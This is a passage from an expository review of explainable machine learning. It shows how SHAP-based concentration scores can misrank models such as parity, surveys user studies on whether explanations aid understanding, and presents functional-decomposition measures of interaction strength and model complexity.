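Every feature therefore has a score of magnitude 1/(2d) in both models, at all 2^d possible inputs. For both models, the entropy is ln d (ln 3 for three inputs), the Gini coefficient is 0 and the L1/L2 ratio is √d. Any other function of the magnitudes would also give the two models the same value, because their magnitudes are identical. Averaging over a dataset first doesn't change this.

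Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions if the baseline is the neutral point (1/2, …, 1/2). The method needs outputs for fractional inputs, and the natural choice for parity is its multilinear polynomial, in which no input has an exponent above 1:

f(x) = 1/2 − 1/2 × (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂) … (1 − 2x_d)

Each factor is +1 for an input of 0 and −1 for an input of 1, so the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of inputs is 1. Write sᵢ for the value of factor i at the actual input. The calculation has three steps:

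1. On the straight line from the baseline, factor i equals α sᵢ, because it is 0 at the baseline and sᵢ at the input.
2. The gradient for input i is the product of the other d − 1 factors, which is α^(d−1) times the product of their signs. The average of α^(d−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/d.
3. Multiplying by the distance xᵢ − 1/2 = −sᵢ/2 gives −(s₁s₂…s_d) / (2d), which is +1/(2d) if the parity is odd and −1/(2d) if it is even.

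For the average model, the gradient is 1/d everywhere and the distance is +1/2 or −1/2, so the attributions also have size 1/(2d).

A different formula for fractional inputs can change the sizes of the attributions. For three inputs, sin²(π(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2) agrees with parity on every yes/no input, but its attributions at (1, 1, 0) are −1/2, −1/2 and +1/2. The summed magnitude triples from 1/2 to 3/2, while the entropy stays at ln 3.

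With ten inputs, every attribution in both models has size 0.05, but the average model is much easier to predict. Switching one of its inputs changes the output by 0.1, and the reader can tell the direction from the sign of the attribution. In the parity model, the same switch changes the output by 1, which is twenty times the attribution. Someone who knows nine of the ten inputs can predict the average to within 0.1 but can only guess the parity.

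Parity is also easy to explain if you already know the rule, which takes one short sentence to state. The attributions don't provide the rule, because each one equals (output − 1/2) / d and so contains no information beyond the output.

Effective complexity can separate the two models because computing it involves running them. Suppose all ten inputs are 1 and the tolerance for the expected squared error is 0.1. Fixing five inputs is enough for the average model, giving an error of 0.075, while the parity model's error stays at 0.5 until all ten are fixed.

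Scores that include interactions can also separate the average model from the parity model. With three inputs, the interaction between two of them is the change in the expected output from learning both together, minus the changes from learning each alone. This is always 0 in the average model. In the parity model, at (1, 1, 1), it is 0 if the third input is unknown and 1/2 if it is known, which averages to 1/4 for every pair. This difference is the best argument for Mariotti and colleagues' SHAP Interaction Length over their plain SHAP Length.

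Including interactions makes an explanation longer. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) points out that SHAP explanations can mislead because they leave out interactions, but that a list of every interacting set grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features there are more than a million sets. *shapiq* (2024), which introduces software for computing interactions, reports that pairwise interactions alone represent real models much more accurately than SHAP scores do. A SHAP explanation may therefore be short because it omits part of what the model does.

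### One feature, used erratically

In the parity example, a complicated model looks no worse than a simple one, and some other models look better than they should. The rival lender with the patternless income table had at most one nonzero attribution per applicant, and the same can happen with a smooth formula. The function f = sin(1000 x₁) goes through about 159 full waves as x₁ rises from 0 to 1, and a change of about 0.003 takes it from a peak to a trough. Because it uses only x₁, its entropy is 0 wherever its attribution isn't zero, while a logistic regression that gives similar weight to 67 features has an entropy close to the maximum of 4.2.

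A plot of the function would expose the problem immediately. Concentration can't, because it counts features and ignores the shape of their effects.

### Copies and filler columns

Concentration also depends on how someone lays out the data. Suppose the lender's software receives every feature k times and gives each copy 1/k of the original weight. The predictions stay the same, but each share pᵢ splits into k equal parts, so the entropy becomes

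−Σ k × (pᵢ/k) × ln(pᵢ/k) = H + ln k.

With twelve copies, the second applicant's entropy rises from 0 to 2.48. Dividing by the maximum entropy doesn't fix this, because the ratio still rises from 0 to 0.69. Her Gini coefficient stays at 0.67 if every feature has twelve copies, but it falls to 0.14 if only income does.

Unused columns have the opposite effect on any measure that takes the number of features into account. If the lender adds 97 columns that its formula ignores, the first applicant's entropy stays at 1.06, but her entropy ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.23, her Gini coefficient rises from 0.14 to 0.97, and the share of features that holds 80% of the importance falls from 100% to 3%. A bank could therefore meet a threshold on Global Feature Importance Spread by adding unused columns to its database.

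The number of features also matters when comparing entropies, because the maximum possible entropy rises with it. Bhatt and colleagues report an average SHAP entropy of 1.36 for a network that classifies irises from 4 measurements and 2.33 for one that predicts sepsis from 17. The iris explanations have lower entropy but are more spread out relative to the maximum for their number of features, at 98% against 82% with natural logarithms.

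Real datasets rarely contain exact copies of features, but they often contain near-copies, and the entropy then also depends on the choice of value function. For the model f = x₁ with a copied feature x₂, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x₁, while conditional SHAP splits it equally. The entropy is therefore 0 with marginal SHAP and ln 2 with conditional SHAP, the lowest and highest possible values for two features.

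### One case at a time or the whole model

To get one entropy for a whole model, one can compute the entropy of each explanation and average the results, or average the attributions first and compute the entropy of the average. One method can give zero when the other gives the maximum possible entropy.

Suppose a hospital scores patients for urgency. Each patient has exactly one of ten complaints, and the data have a column for each complaint, which contains its severity if the patient has it and zero otherwise. The score is the sum of the columns. With a baseline of zeros, each patient's explanation has one nonzero attribution, so its entropy is 0. If the complaints are equally common and equally severe on average, the ten average attributions are equal, and their entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The same model therefore appears as simple as possible when entropy is calculated for each patient,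 and as complex as possible when it is calculated from the averages.

Each answer suits a different reader. A nurse who wants to know why one patient ranks high has one number to read, while an auditor has ten columns to check. A single score for the model must suit one of them better than the other.

Munoz and colleagues have a separate metric for how much the explanations vary between cases. It measures the spread of importance in each case and then how unevenly those spreads are distributed. For the hospital, the version with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives every patient the same value, ln 10, so the explanations score as perfectly stable even though patients with different complaints have no important feature in common.

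### What concentration measures

A concentration score shows how many features an attribution method spreads the credit over, for a given reference, value function and list of features. That is useful for deciding how many features to show someone. If e^H is about 3, a list of the top three will usually cover most of the credit, and effective complexity can show whether those three are enough to keep the prediction roughly the same.

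The scores also help to choose between similarly faithful explanations of the same prediction. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, uses entropy and effective complexity in this way, to assess how easily a user can interpret an explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend their metrics for picking a few explanations to test on people, and say the metrics can't replace those tests.

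How much simplicity matters depends on the reader. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires, but they find that the formulas in use all measure size in some way. In their examples, a loan applicant needs a reasonably short list with no false leads, while a scientist studying how proteins interact may accept a longer list with some false leads, because omitting a real one could hide a discovery.

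Concentration can also indicate which of two models is easier to understand, if they differ in little else. Suppose a bank fits two linear regressions to the same 67 columns, and one gives a nonzero weight to only five of them. With the same reference and method, that model's explanations will usually have lower entropy. The model is also easier to understand, because a reader has five weights to learn instead of 67.

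## Whether attribution scores predict what people understand

Many researchers assume that people find sparser explanations easier to understand. For this reason, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) prefers explanations in which only a few words or word pieces get high scores. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) makes the same assumption about heatmaps on photographs. Several experiments have tested this kind of assumption by measuring what people can do with different explanations.

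### How researchers measure understanding

The most direct measure is simulation, in which participants predict the model's output for a new input. Because SHAP satisfies completeness, participants who see the scores for that input and know the average output can calculate the prediction by adding them together. This works even for the parity model and requires no understanding of it. A fair test therefore withholds the attributions for the input being predicted, or asks how the output would change if one feature changed.

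Researchers also check whether people notice the model's mistakes, and whether they decide faster or more accurately with an explanation than without one. The easiest method is to ask people how clear an explanation was, how confident they feel, or which of two explanations they prefer. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), for example, has participants choose between pairs of text explanations built from TreeSHAP scores.

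These measures can give different results for the same explanation. Someone who can simulate a model perfectly will also predict its mistakes, but won't recognise them as mistakes without knowing something about the subject. Someone may make good decisions just by copying an accurate model. People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures in the same 200 people. Participants saw wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain part of the curve contained a peak or a valley. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. One group saw heatmaps that marked the deciding part of each curve, and the other groups saw heatmaps shifted sideways to overlap it by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

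Participants shown correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the classes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The other groups scored 63%, 54% and 53%. Of the 51 people shown correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% right, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

Self-reports were even less reliable. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct heatmaps. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero when they weren't.

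Summed magnitude and entropy would be about the same for all four groups in the experiment, because Baer and colleagues moved the highlighted region without changing its size or intensity. Yet one group could often predict the AI, while two others could barely do better than chance. The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real AI and no group without heatmaps, so it's unclear whether the badly shifted heatmaps were useless or misleading.

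### Models with two features or eight

A regression with five weights should be easier to understand than one with 67, and there is good experimental evidence for a smaller version of this comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. In the first three, participants saw a model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and they saw it either with its weights or as a black box. The two models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

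In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights did best, while those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Having fewer features therefore made the model easier to simulate when its weights were visible, and eight weights seem to have been too many for people to use.

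Despite this advantage, when participants made their own price estimates, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Participants would have made better estimates by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, the group that saw the two-feature model did report slightly more confidence in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment didn't reproduce this difference.

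To test whether people notice mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than those who saw a black box. The number of features didn't seem to have a strong effect.

The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who got a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

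An entropy score would probably rank the two-feature model as more explainable than the eight-feature one. If people can see the weights, that ranking would match how well they can simulate each model, but it wouldn't predict how well they use the models or catch their errors.

### Longer explanations take longer to read

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied the length of the explanation rather than the size of the model. Participants used lists of if-then rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit an imaginary alien. The analysis covers the 367 of 900 recruits who met the inclusion criteria, mainly by answering a set of practice questions correctly.

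Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra concept (a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly) added about six seconds. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. An earlier paper on the same question, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also reports that people were less satisfied with more complex explanations.

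Participants had instructions to put accuracy before speed, so they probably took the time they needed. Under time pressure, a longer explanation might reduce accuracy instead. The results also suggest that counting items is a crude way to measure mental effort, since one new concept added about as much time as six extra lines. Giving the concepts names made people 8 to 13 seconds slower, although it shortened the individual rules.

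### Eight versions of SHAP in a risk-review task

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common measures of explanation quality predict how people respond to explanations. It used SHAP scores, unlike the experiments with heatmaps, apartment prices and if-then rules. The researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the University of Porto. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit risk, one on income and one on maternal health.

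For each case, participants saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a tree-based model. In all conditions except a control, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

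The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Two are the marginal and conditional versions, and two use fixed baselines, one of zeros and one of averages. The uniform version draws values evenly from a fixed range, and the joint-marginal version draws each absent feature separately from the data. The counterfactual version uses altered inputs that lead to a different output, and the filtered conditional version uses only background cases whose output falls in a chosen range.

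Here are the estimated effects, after controlling for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience, among other things:

| Version of SHAP | Average sparsity rank | Accuracy | Median time | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
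| Marginal | 4.40 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

The sparsity ranks come from the L1/L2 ratio, and a rank of 1 is the sparsest. Time is a multiple of the time people took without an explanation. Accuracy, clarity and confidence are odds ratios, so a value of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, while clarity is relative to the average explanation.

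None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the joint-marginal version, the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right 76% to 87% of the time with one. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

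Participants found the joint-marginal explanations clearer than average, and the zero-baseline, uniform and filtered conditional ones more confusing than average. The zero-baseline explanations slowed the typical review by 16%, and the uniform ones slowed it by 11%. Participants' confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy fits that concern. The evidence would be stronger if people accepted more of the model's mistakes when they saw an explanation, but the study doesn't report this separately.

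The SHAP scores were also approximations. Exact calculation is too slow for live fraud checks, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores. The networks' top feature matched KernelSHAP's 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. The researchers attribute the differences between versions to their definitions and not to approximation error, which seems too strong for the conditional and counterfactual versions. Those versions also raised confidence most, so people may have gained confidence from charts that often had the wrong feature at the top.

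### Sparsity and faithfulness as predictors

Using the same controls, the researchers then used the properties of each explanation, including its sparsity and its results on deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness, to predict whether participants would find it clear and feel confident. None of the properties was positively associated with clarity or confidence. The paper reports that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, but it gives the sizes of these estimates only in a chart.

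The table's averages also fit poorly with the idea that sparser explanations are clearer. The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, yet participants found it confusing.

However, participants always saw four features, whether the SHAP scores were concentrated on a few or spread over many. The result is therefore evidence against using the L1/L2 ratio to predict clarity when the display shows a fixed number of features, but it provides little evidence on whether people would find four bars easier to read than twenty.

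Participants also never had to predict the model's output, because it was already on the screen. The study measured decisions and impressions, so a property that predicted neither might still be related to how well people can predict a model's output. The study was also limited to tabular data and a single interface, and only a few participants were professionals. Results might differ for images and text.

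### Confidence can fall for good reasons

If sparse explanations do make people less confident, that isn't necessarily a drawback. *Summarize with Caution* describes interviews with ten machine learning developers, all of whom used rankings of features by average absolute attribution in their work. In a second study, seven of them looked at the usual SHAP ranking for a model and explained what they thought the model had learned, then did so again with three more rankings of the same features.

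The extra rankings used the full range of each feature's SHAP scores, the range without the top and bottom 5% of scores, and how often the feature was among the top three for an individual prediction. One model used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by the average size of their SHAP scores, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a smaller average (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%.

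Developers who had described the model in terms of a few top features became less sure of their answers. One said, "Now I'm a little hesitant". They also found things to investigate, such as diastolic blood pressure readings below 20, which are probably data errors. Several worried that comparing rankings would take too long in practice.

Nobody tested whether the developers could predict the models better afterwards, and seven interviews are a small sample. Still, someone who had read only the first ranking could easily have assumed that capital gains mattered for most people, so losing some confidence was reasonable. An explainability score based on users' confidence would have favoured the single ranking.

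People also don't reliably take more care when an explanation is wrong. In a clinical decision task in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with combined text and visual explanations. The correctness of the explanation had no significant effect on this time. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations made people rely on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced this over-reliance.

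### Screening explanations before user tests

Researchers who score explanations by sparsity or entropy could reply that they don't need these scores to measure understanding. User studies are slow and expensive, so a quick, inexpensive score would be useful even if it only helped to decide which explanations to test on people.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes a good case for screening, but with a different kind of proxy. The researchers train a machine learning model, which they call an agent, on the information participants would get, and test whether it can answer the questions participants would face. If the agent can't learn to answer them from a type of explanation, people probably can't either.

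The researchers tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and detecting errors in a model's training data. When the agents did much better with one explanation than another, so did people. The researchers recommend considering only statistically significant differences, and say the method should inform user studies rather than replace them. An agent can also use information that people would overlook. For example, it could learn to predict a model's output by adding up the SHAP scores, which few participants would think of doing.

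Language models can stand in for readers too. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models judged whether a model's output would be higher, lower or similar in a changed case. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 58% when they also had a written explanation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time. These results are a reason to doubt that SHAP scores would help people much with such questions, though confirming this would take a test with people.

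Sparsity would have been a poor way to choose which versions to test in the Feedzai and Porto study. The three versions with the best average sparsity ranks included two of the three that participants found confusing and left out the one they found clearest.

Faithfulness is easier to defend as a way to rule out poor explanations, since hardly anyone in Baer and colleagues' experiment could predict what the AI would do when the heatmap overlapped the right region by 70% or less. But small differences in faithfulness may not matter. The experiment was inconclusive about whether 100% overlap was better than 85%, and it found no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues also describe an earlier study of real attribution methods for images, which found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model. The methods differed in appearance and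 complexity too, which could have hidden a link.

Longer explanations take longer to read, so a length limit is reasonable when readers have little time. But it doesn't require a sparser attribution method, because designers can show only the top few features from any method, as the Feedzai and Porto researchers did.

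## Measuring interactions and the shape of effects instead

Scores built on attributions can't distinguish the average model from the parity model, because the attributions have the same size in both. Other measures of interpretability are computed from the function itself, so they can differ between the two models.

### Splitting a function into effects

Functional decomposition writes a model as a sum of simpler functions:

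f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a main effect, which depends on one feature and fits on a simple plot. Each fᵢⱼ is a pairwise interaction, and the sum continues up to a single interaction among all the features. A model with 10 features has 1,024 parts: the constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 larger ones.

Different sets of main effects and interactions can add up to the same function. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that one could set the main effects to zero and move everything into the interactions. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) makes the decomposition unique when the features are independent. It sets f₀ to the average output. A feature's main effect is the average output when its value is known, minus f₀. The interaction between two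 features is the average output when both values are known, minus f₀ and both main effects. Higher-order interactions follow the same pattern. The uniqueness proof for the Shapley value uses the same pieces, but there they are numbers for one prediction, while here they are functions of the input.

Apart from the constant, each part averages zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the output. Here is the split for the two toy models, with three independent inputs that are equally likely to be 0 or 1:

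| Source of variance | Average | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 1/12 | 0 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way interaction | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/12 | 1/4 |

In the average model, each main effect is +1/6 or −1/6, so its variance is 1/36, and the three variances sum to 1/12. In the parity model, knowing one or two inputs leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the main effects and pairwise interactions are all zero. Only the three-way interaction remains, and it is +1/2 or −1/2, with a variance of 1/4. Interactions therefore account for all of the variance in the parity model and none in the average model.

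The split depends on the data as well as the formula. For the product x₁x₂ of two independent 0/1 inputs, the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance if each input is 1 in 10% of cases, a third if each is 1 half the time, and only 5% if each is 1 in 90% of cases. The last figure is low because x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals the product except when both inputs are 0, which is then rare. A bank could get quite different results for one model on two groups of customers.

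### What SHAP importance hides

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show that a feature's marginal SHAP score is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. One of their examples is the function

f = x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄.

They report that SHAP importance, the average absolute SHAP score, ranks x₁ and x₃ as equally important and x₂ and x₄ as less important. The exact values depend on the data. If each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, every term of the formula is one part of the decomposition, and the average absolute values are:

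| Feature | SHAP importance | Main effect | Share of x₂x₃ | Share of −2x₂x₃x₄ | Sum of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| x₂ | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| x₃ | 1.08 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| x₄ | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

x₁ and x₃ have similar SHAP importance, but only x₁ has an effect that a reader can predict without knowing the other features. SHAP also ranks x₄ below x₁, although switching x₄ always changes the output by 4 and switching x₁ changes it by 2. x₄ acts only through an interaction with two other features, which share the credit and determine the direction of its effect. Interactions account for 5/7 of the variance in this model's output, or about 71%.

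The last column shows an alternative measure of importance from the same paper. It adds the absolute values of the parts, so they can't cancel, and x₂ moves above x₁. Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure still lacks a theoretical justification.

Cancelling can also hide a feature's effects in a single prediction. One example is the model f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the SHAP score of x₁ is 0 because its main effect of +0.4 cancels its −0.4 share of the interaction.

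Real data can contain features that matter only through interactions. In a model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that the working-day feature had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour of the day. On working days the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night.

### Three measures of a model's complexity

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) uses the decomposition to define three scores that work for any kind of model.

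To count the features a model uses, the software picks some cases from the data, swaps in another value for one feature, and counts that feature as used if any prediction changes. With 10 cases, the count for decision trees was off by 0.28 features on average, and with 500 it was exact.

Interaction strength is the share of the variance in the predictions that main effects leave out:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − main-effects model(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

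The main effects here are accumulated local effects. The method moves a feature in small steps, averages the change in output at each step over cases that already have similar values of that feature, and adds up these averages. Interaction strength is 0 for the average model and 1 for the parity model.

Main effect complexity is roughly the number of parameters needed to approximate each main effect with straight line segments, to within a small error. The overall score averages this over the features, giving more weight to those with larger effects. A linear effect of a numerical feature scores 1. The function sin(1000x₁) has an attribution entropy of zero but a high main effect complexity, because it needs about 300 segments. In practice, the software stops at a maximum number of segments and reports the complexity at that point.

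Multiplying the loan formula by 10 or adding unused columns changes none of the three scores. The choice between raw scores and probabilities still matters. The loan formula has an interaction strength of 0 for the raw score but more than 0 for the probability, because the logistic function makes the effect of income on the probability depend on debt.

### How much accuracy a simpler model costs

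Molnar and colleagues used the scores to search for models that predict the quality of white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. The search minimised prediction error and all three scores at once, and it returned 27 models, each a different compromise. Four of them were:

| Model | Average error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
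| Most accurate with interaction strength of at most 0.2 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Most accurate with linear main effects | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Most accurate with at most 7 features | 0.59 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Limiting interactions made the predictions noticeably worse here, but it doesn't always. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a support vector machine and a random forest had the same error. The support vector machine had linear main effects and an interaction strength of 0.12, against 0.30 for the forest, so a user can choose it without losing accuracy. On a dataset about superconductors, however, the random forest had half the squared error of a linear model.

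Small differences in these scores may mean little. A decision tree that used only one feature of the abalone data got an interaction strength of 0.02, even though a model that uses one feature can't have interactions.

In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) score a model on the share of features it uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features with a non-monotone effect, meaning that increasing the feature sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. These scores count features and pairs without measuring the strength of their effects. If a first feature interacts with a second and the second with a third, the first and third also count as an interacting pair.

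They built a search method that sets these limits while it tunes XGBoost, and tested it on 20 yes/no classification tasks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On the philippine task, which has 308 features, ordinary XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.864 using every feature and interaction. The new method's best models reached 0.860 with 29% of the features and 11% of the interactions.

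For a task that predicts days of high ozone from 72 measurements, the paper lists a range of models, including these:

| Model | AUC | Features | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost tuned only for performance | 0.915 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best model from the new method | 0.906 | 43% | 15% | 43% |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Five features, from the new method | 0.878 | 7% | 0% | 1% |
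| One feature, from the new method | 0.802 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The five-feature model's AUC is 0.037 lower than XGBoost's, but five curves describe its raw score completely, which is a good trade-off for many purposes.

The last column somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Schneider and colleagues counted a feature as monotone only if a constraint or the type of model guaranteed it, and didn't test whether the effects were monotone in practice. Ordinary XGBoost's features were therefore 100% non-monotone by assumption.

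Schneider and colleagues' scores also share two weaknesses with the concentration measures. Unused columns lower the scores, because they are proportions, and the scores don't distinguish the rival lender's patternless income table from a smooth curve with a single peak. The researchers acknowledge that a model with low scores can still be complex.

### Tools that report what a simple summary leaves out

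Software for these measures is now readily available in Python and R. The *Feature Interactions* page of the Python package scikit-explain documents interaction strength and main effect complexity. The R package hstats reports the share of prediction variability that main effects don't explain, along with statistics for single features, pairs and triples.

*midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) introduces another R package, which approximates a model's predictions as closely as possible with a sum of main effects and pairwise interactions. The package then reports the "uninterpreted variation ratio", the share of the variance in the predictions that this sum misses. For a neural network trained on simulated data with ten features, the ratio was 0.0012 on the training data and 0.0053 on new data. The paper recommends checking the ratio on new data because the fitted sum can match the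 training predictions too closely.

This was an easy test, since the formula behind the data had one pairwise interaction and no interactions among three or more inputs. For the parity model with three inputs, the ratio would be 1. Even a very low ratio doesn't mean the summary is short. The fitted sum had 10 main effects and 45 pairwise interactions, most of which corresponded to nothing in the formula.

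Results on other data vary. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduced more than 80% of the variance in the predictions for all four kinds of model on every dataset. In one test in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), main effects alone reproduced 54%, and a much larger set of terms reproduced 77%. SHAP scores don't show how much the main effects leave out, because completeness holds however strong the interactions are.

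### Correlated features

The parts of a decomposition are no longer unique when features depend on each other. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the function f = x₁ can also be written as f = x₂ or f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. If the features are also binary, the product x₁x₂ equals x₁ on every input that occurs, so the same predictions can be described with or without an interaction.

Asashiba and colleagues settle this by choosing the parts with the smallest squared size, which splits f = x₁ equally between x₁ and its copy. They argue that two models with identical predictions on all realistic inputs should have the same decomposition. To test this, they trained 50 neural networks on data in which two features were nearly equal. Their method recovered similar, accurate curves each time. Partial dependence plots were inaccurate because they average the output over all values of the other feature, using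 combinations of values that never occurred in the data.

As with conditional SHAP, the drawback of that stability is that features the model ignores get credit. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* traces the ambiguity to gaps in the data rather than to any particular method, so better software won't remove it. An auditor who reports an interaction score for correlated data should also report how the software selected one of the possible decompositions.

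### The cost of larger interactions

Measuring interaction strength takes little computation, because it requires only the main effects and a subtraction. Identifying the interactions themselves is much harder. With the settings Asashiba and colleagues used for their timing tests, main effects and pairwise interactions required 3,400 parameters for 16 features, and by the same formula they would require about 126,000 for 100 features. Adding three-way interactions would require far more. Hiabu and colleagues can compute every interaction exactly for some tree-based models, because each tree uses only a few features, but they consider this infeasible for most other models with many features.

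Molnar and colleagues note that their single score for interactions doesn't separate pairs from larger groups. Two models with an interaction strength of 0.3 could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to explain. One might have a single pairwise interaction that fits on a heatmap, while the other might have hundreds of interactions that each involve five or six features.

### Features that mean nothing to people

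None of these scores depends on what the features mean. A linear classifier that takes the pixels of a photograph has no interactions and straight main effects, but a reader learns almost nothing from the weight of pixel 4,012. A developer could exploit this by feeding a neural network's output into a formula with one weight. An auditor who sees only the formula would find one feature, no interactions and a linear effect.

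The scores can also be too harsh. Parity gets the worst possible interaction strength even though its rule is short, and Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short decision trees can score badly too. Their two-level tree, which is easy to follow on paper, had an interaction strength of 0.22 on the superconductor data.

Researchers have largely not tested whether the scores predict what people understand. Neither Molnar and colleagues nor Schneider and colleagues ran an experiment with users. The apartment-price experiments support counting features, at least when people can see the weights. The argument for measuring interactions is mainly technical. The stronger the interactions are, the less a feature's average curve resembles its curve for any particular case. This mismatch probably also makes a model harder for people to predict. Researchers could test this by showing people equally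 accurate models that use the same features but differ in interaction strength.
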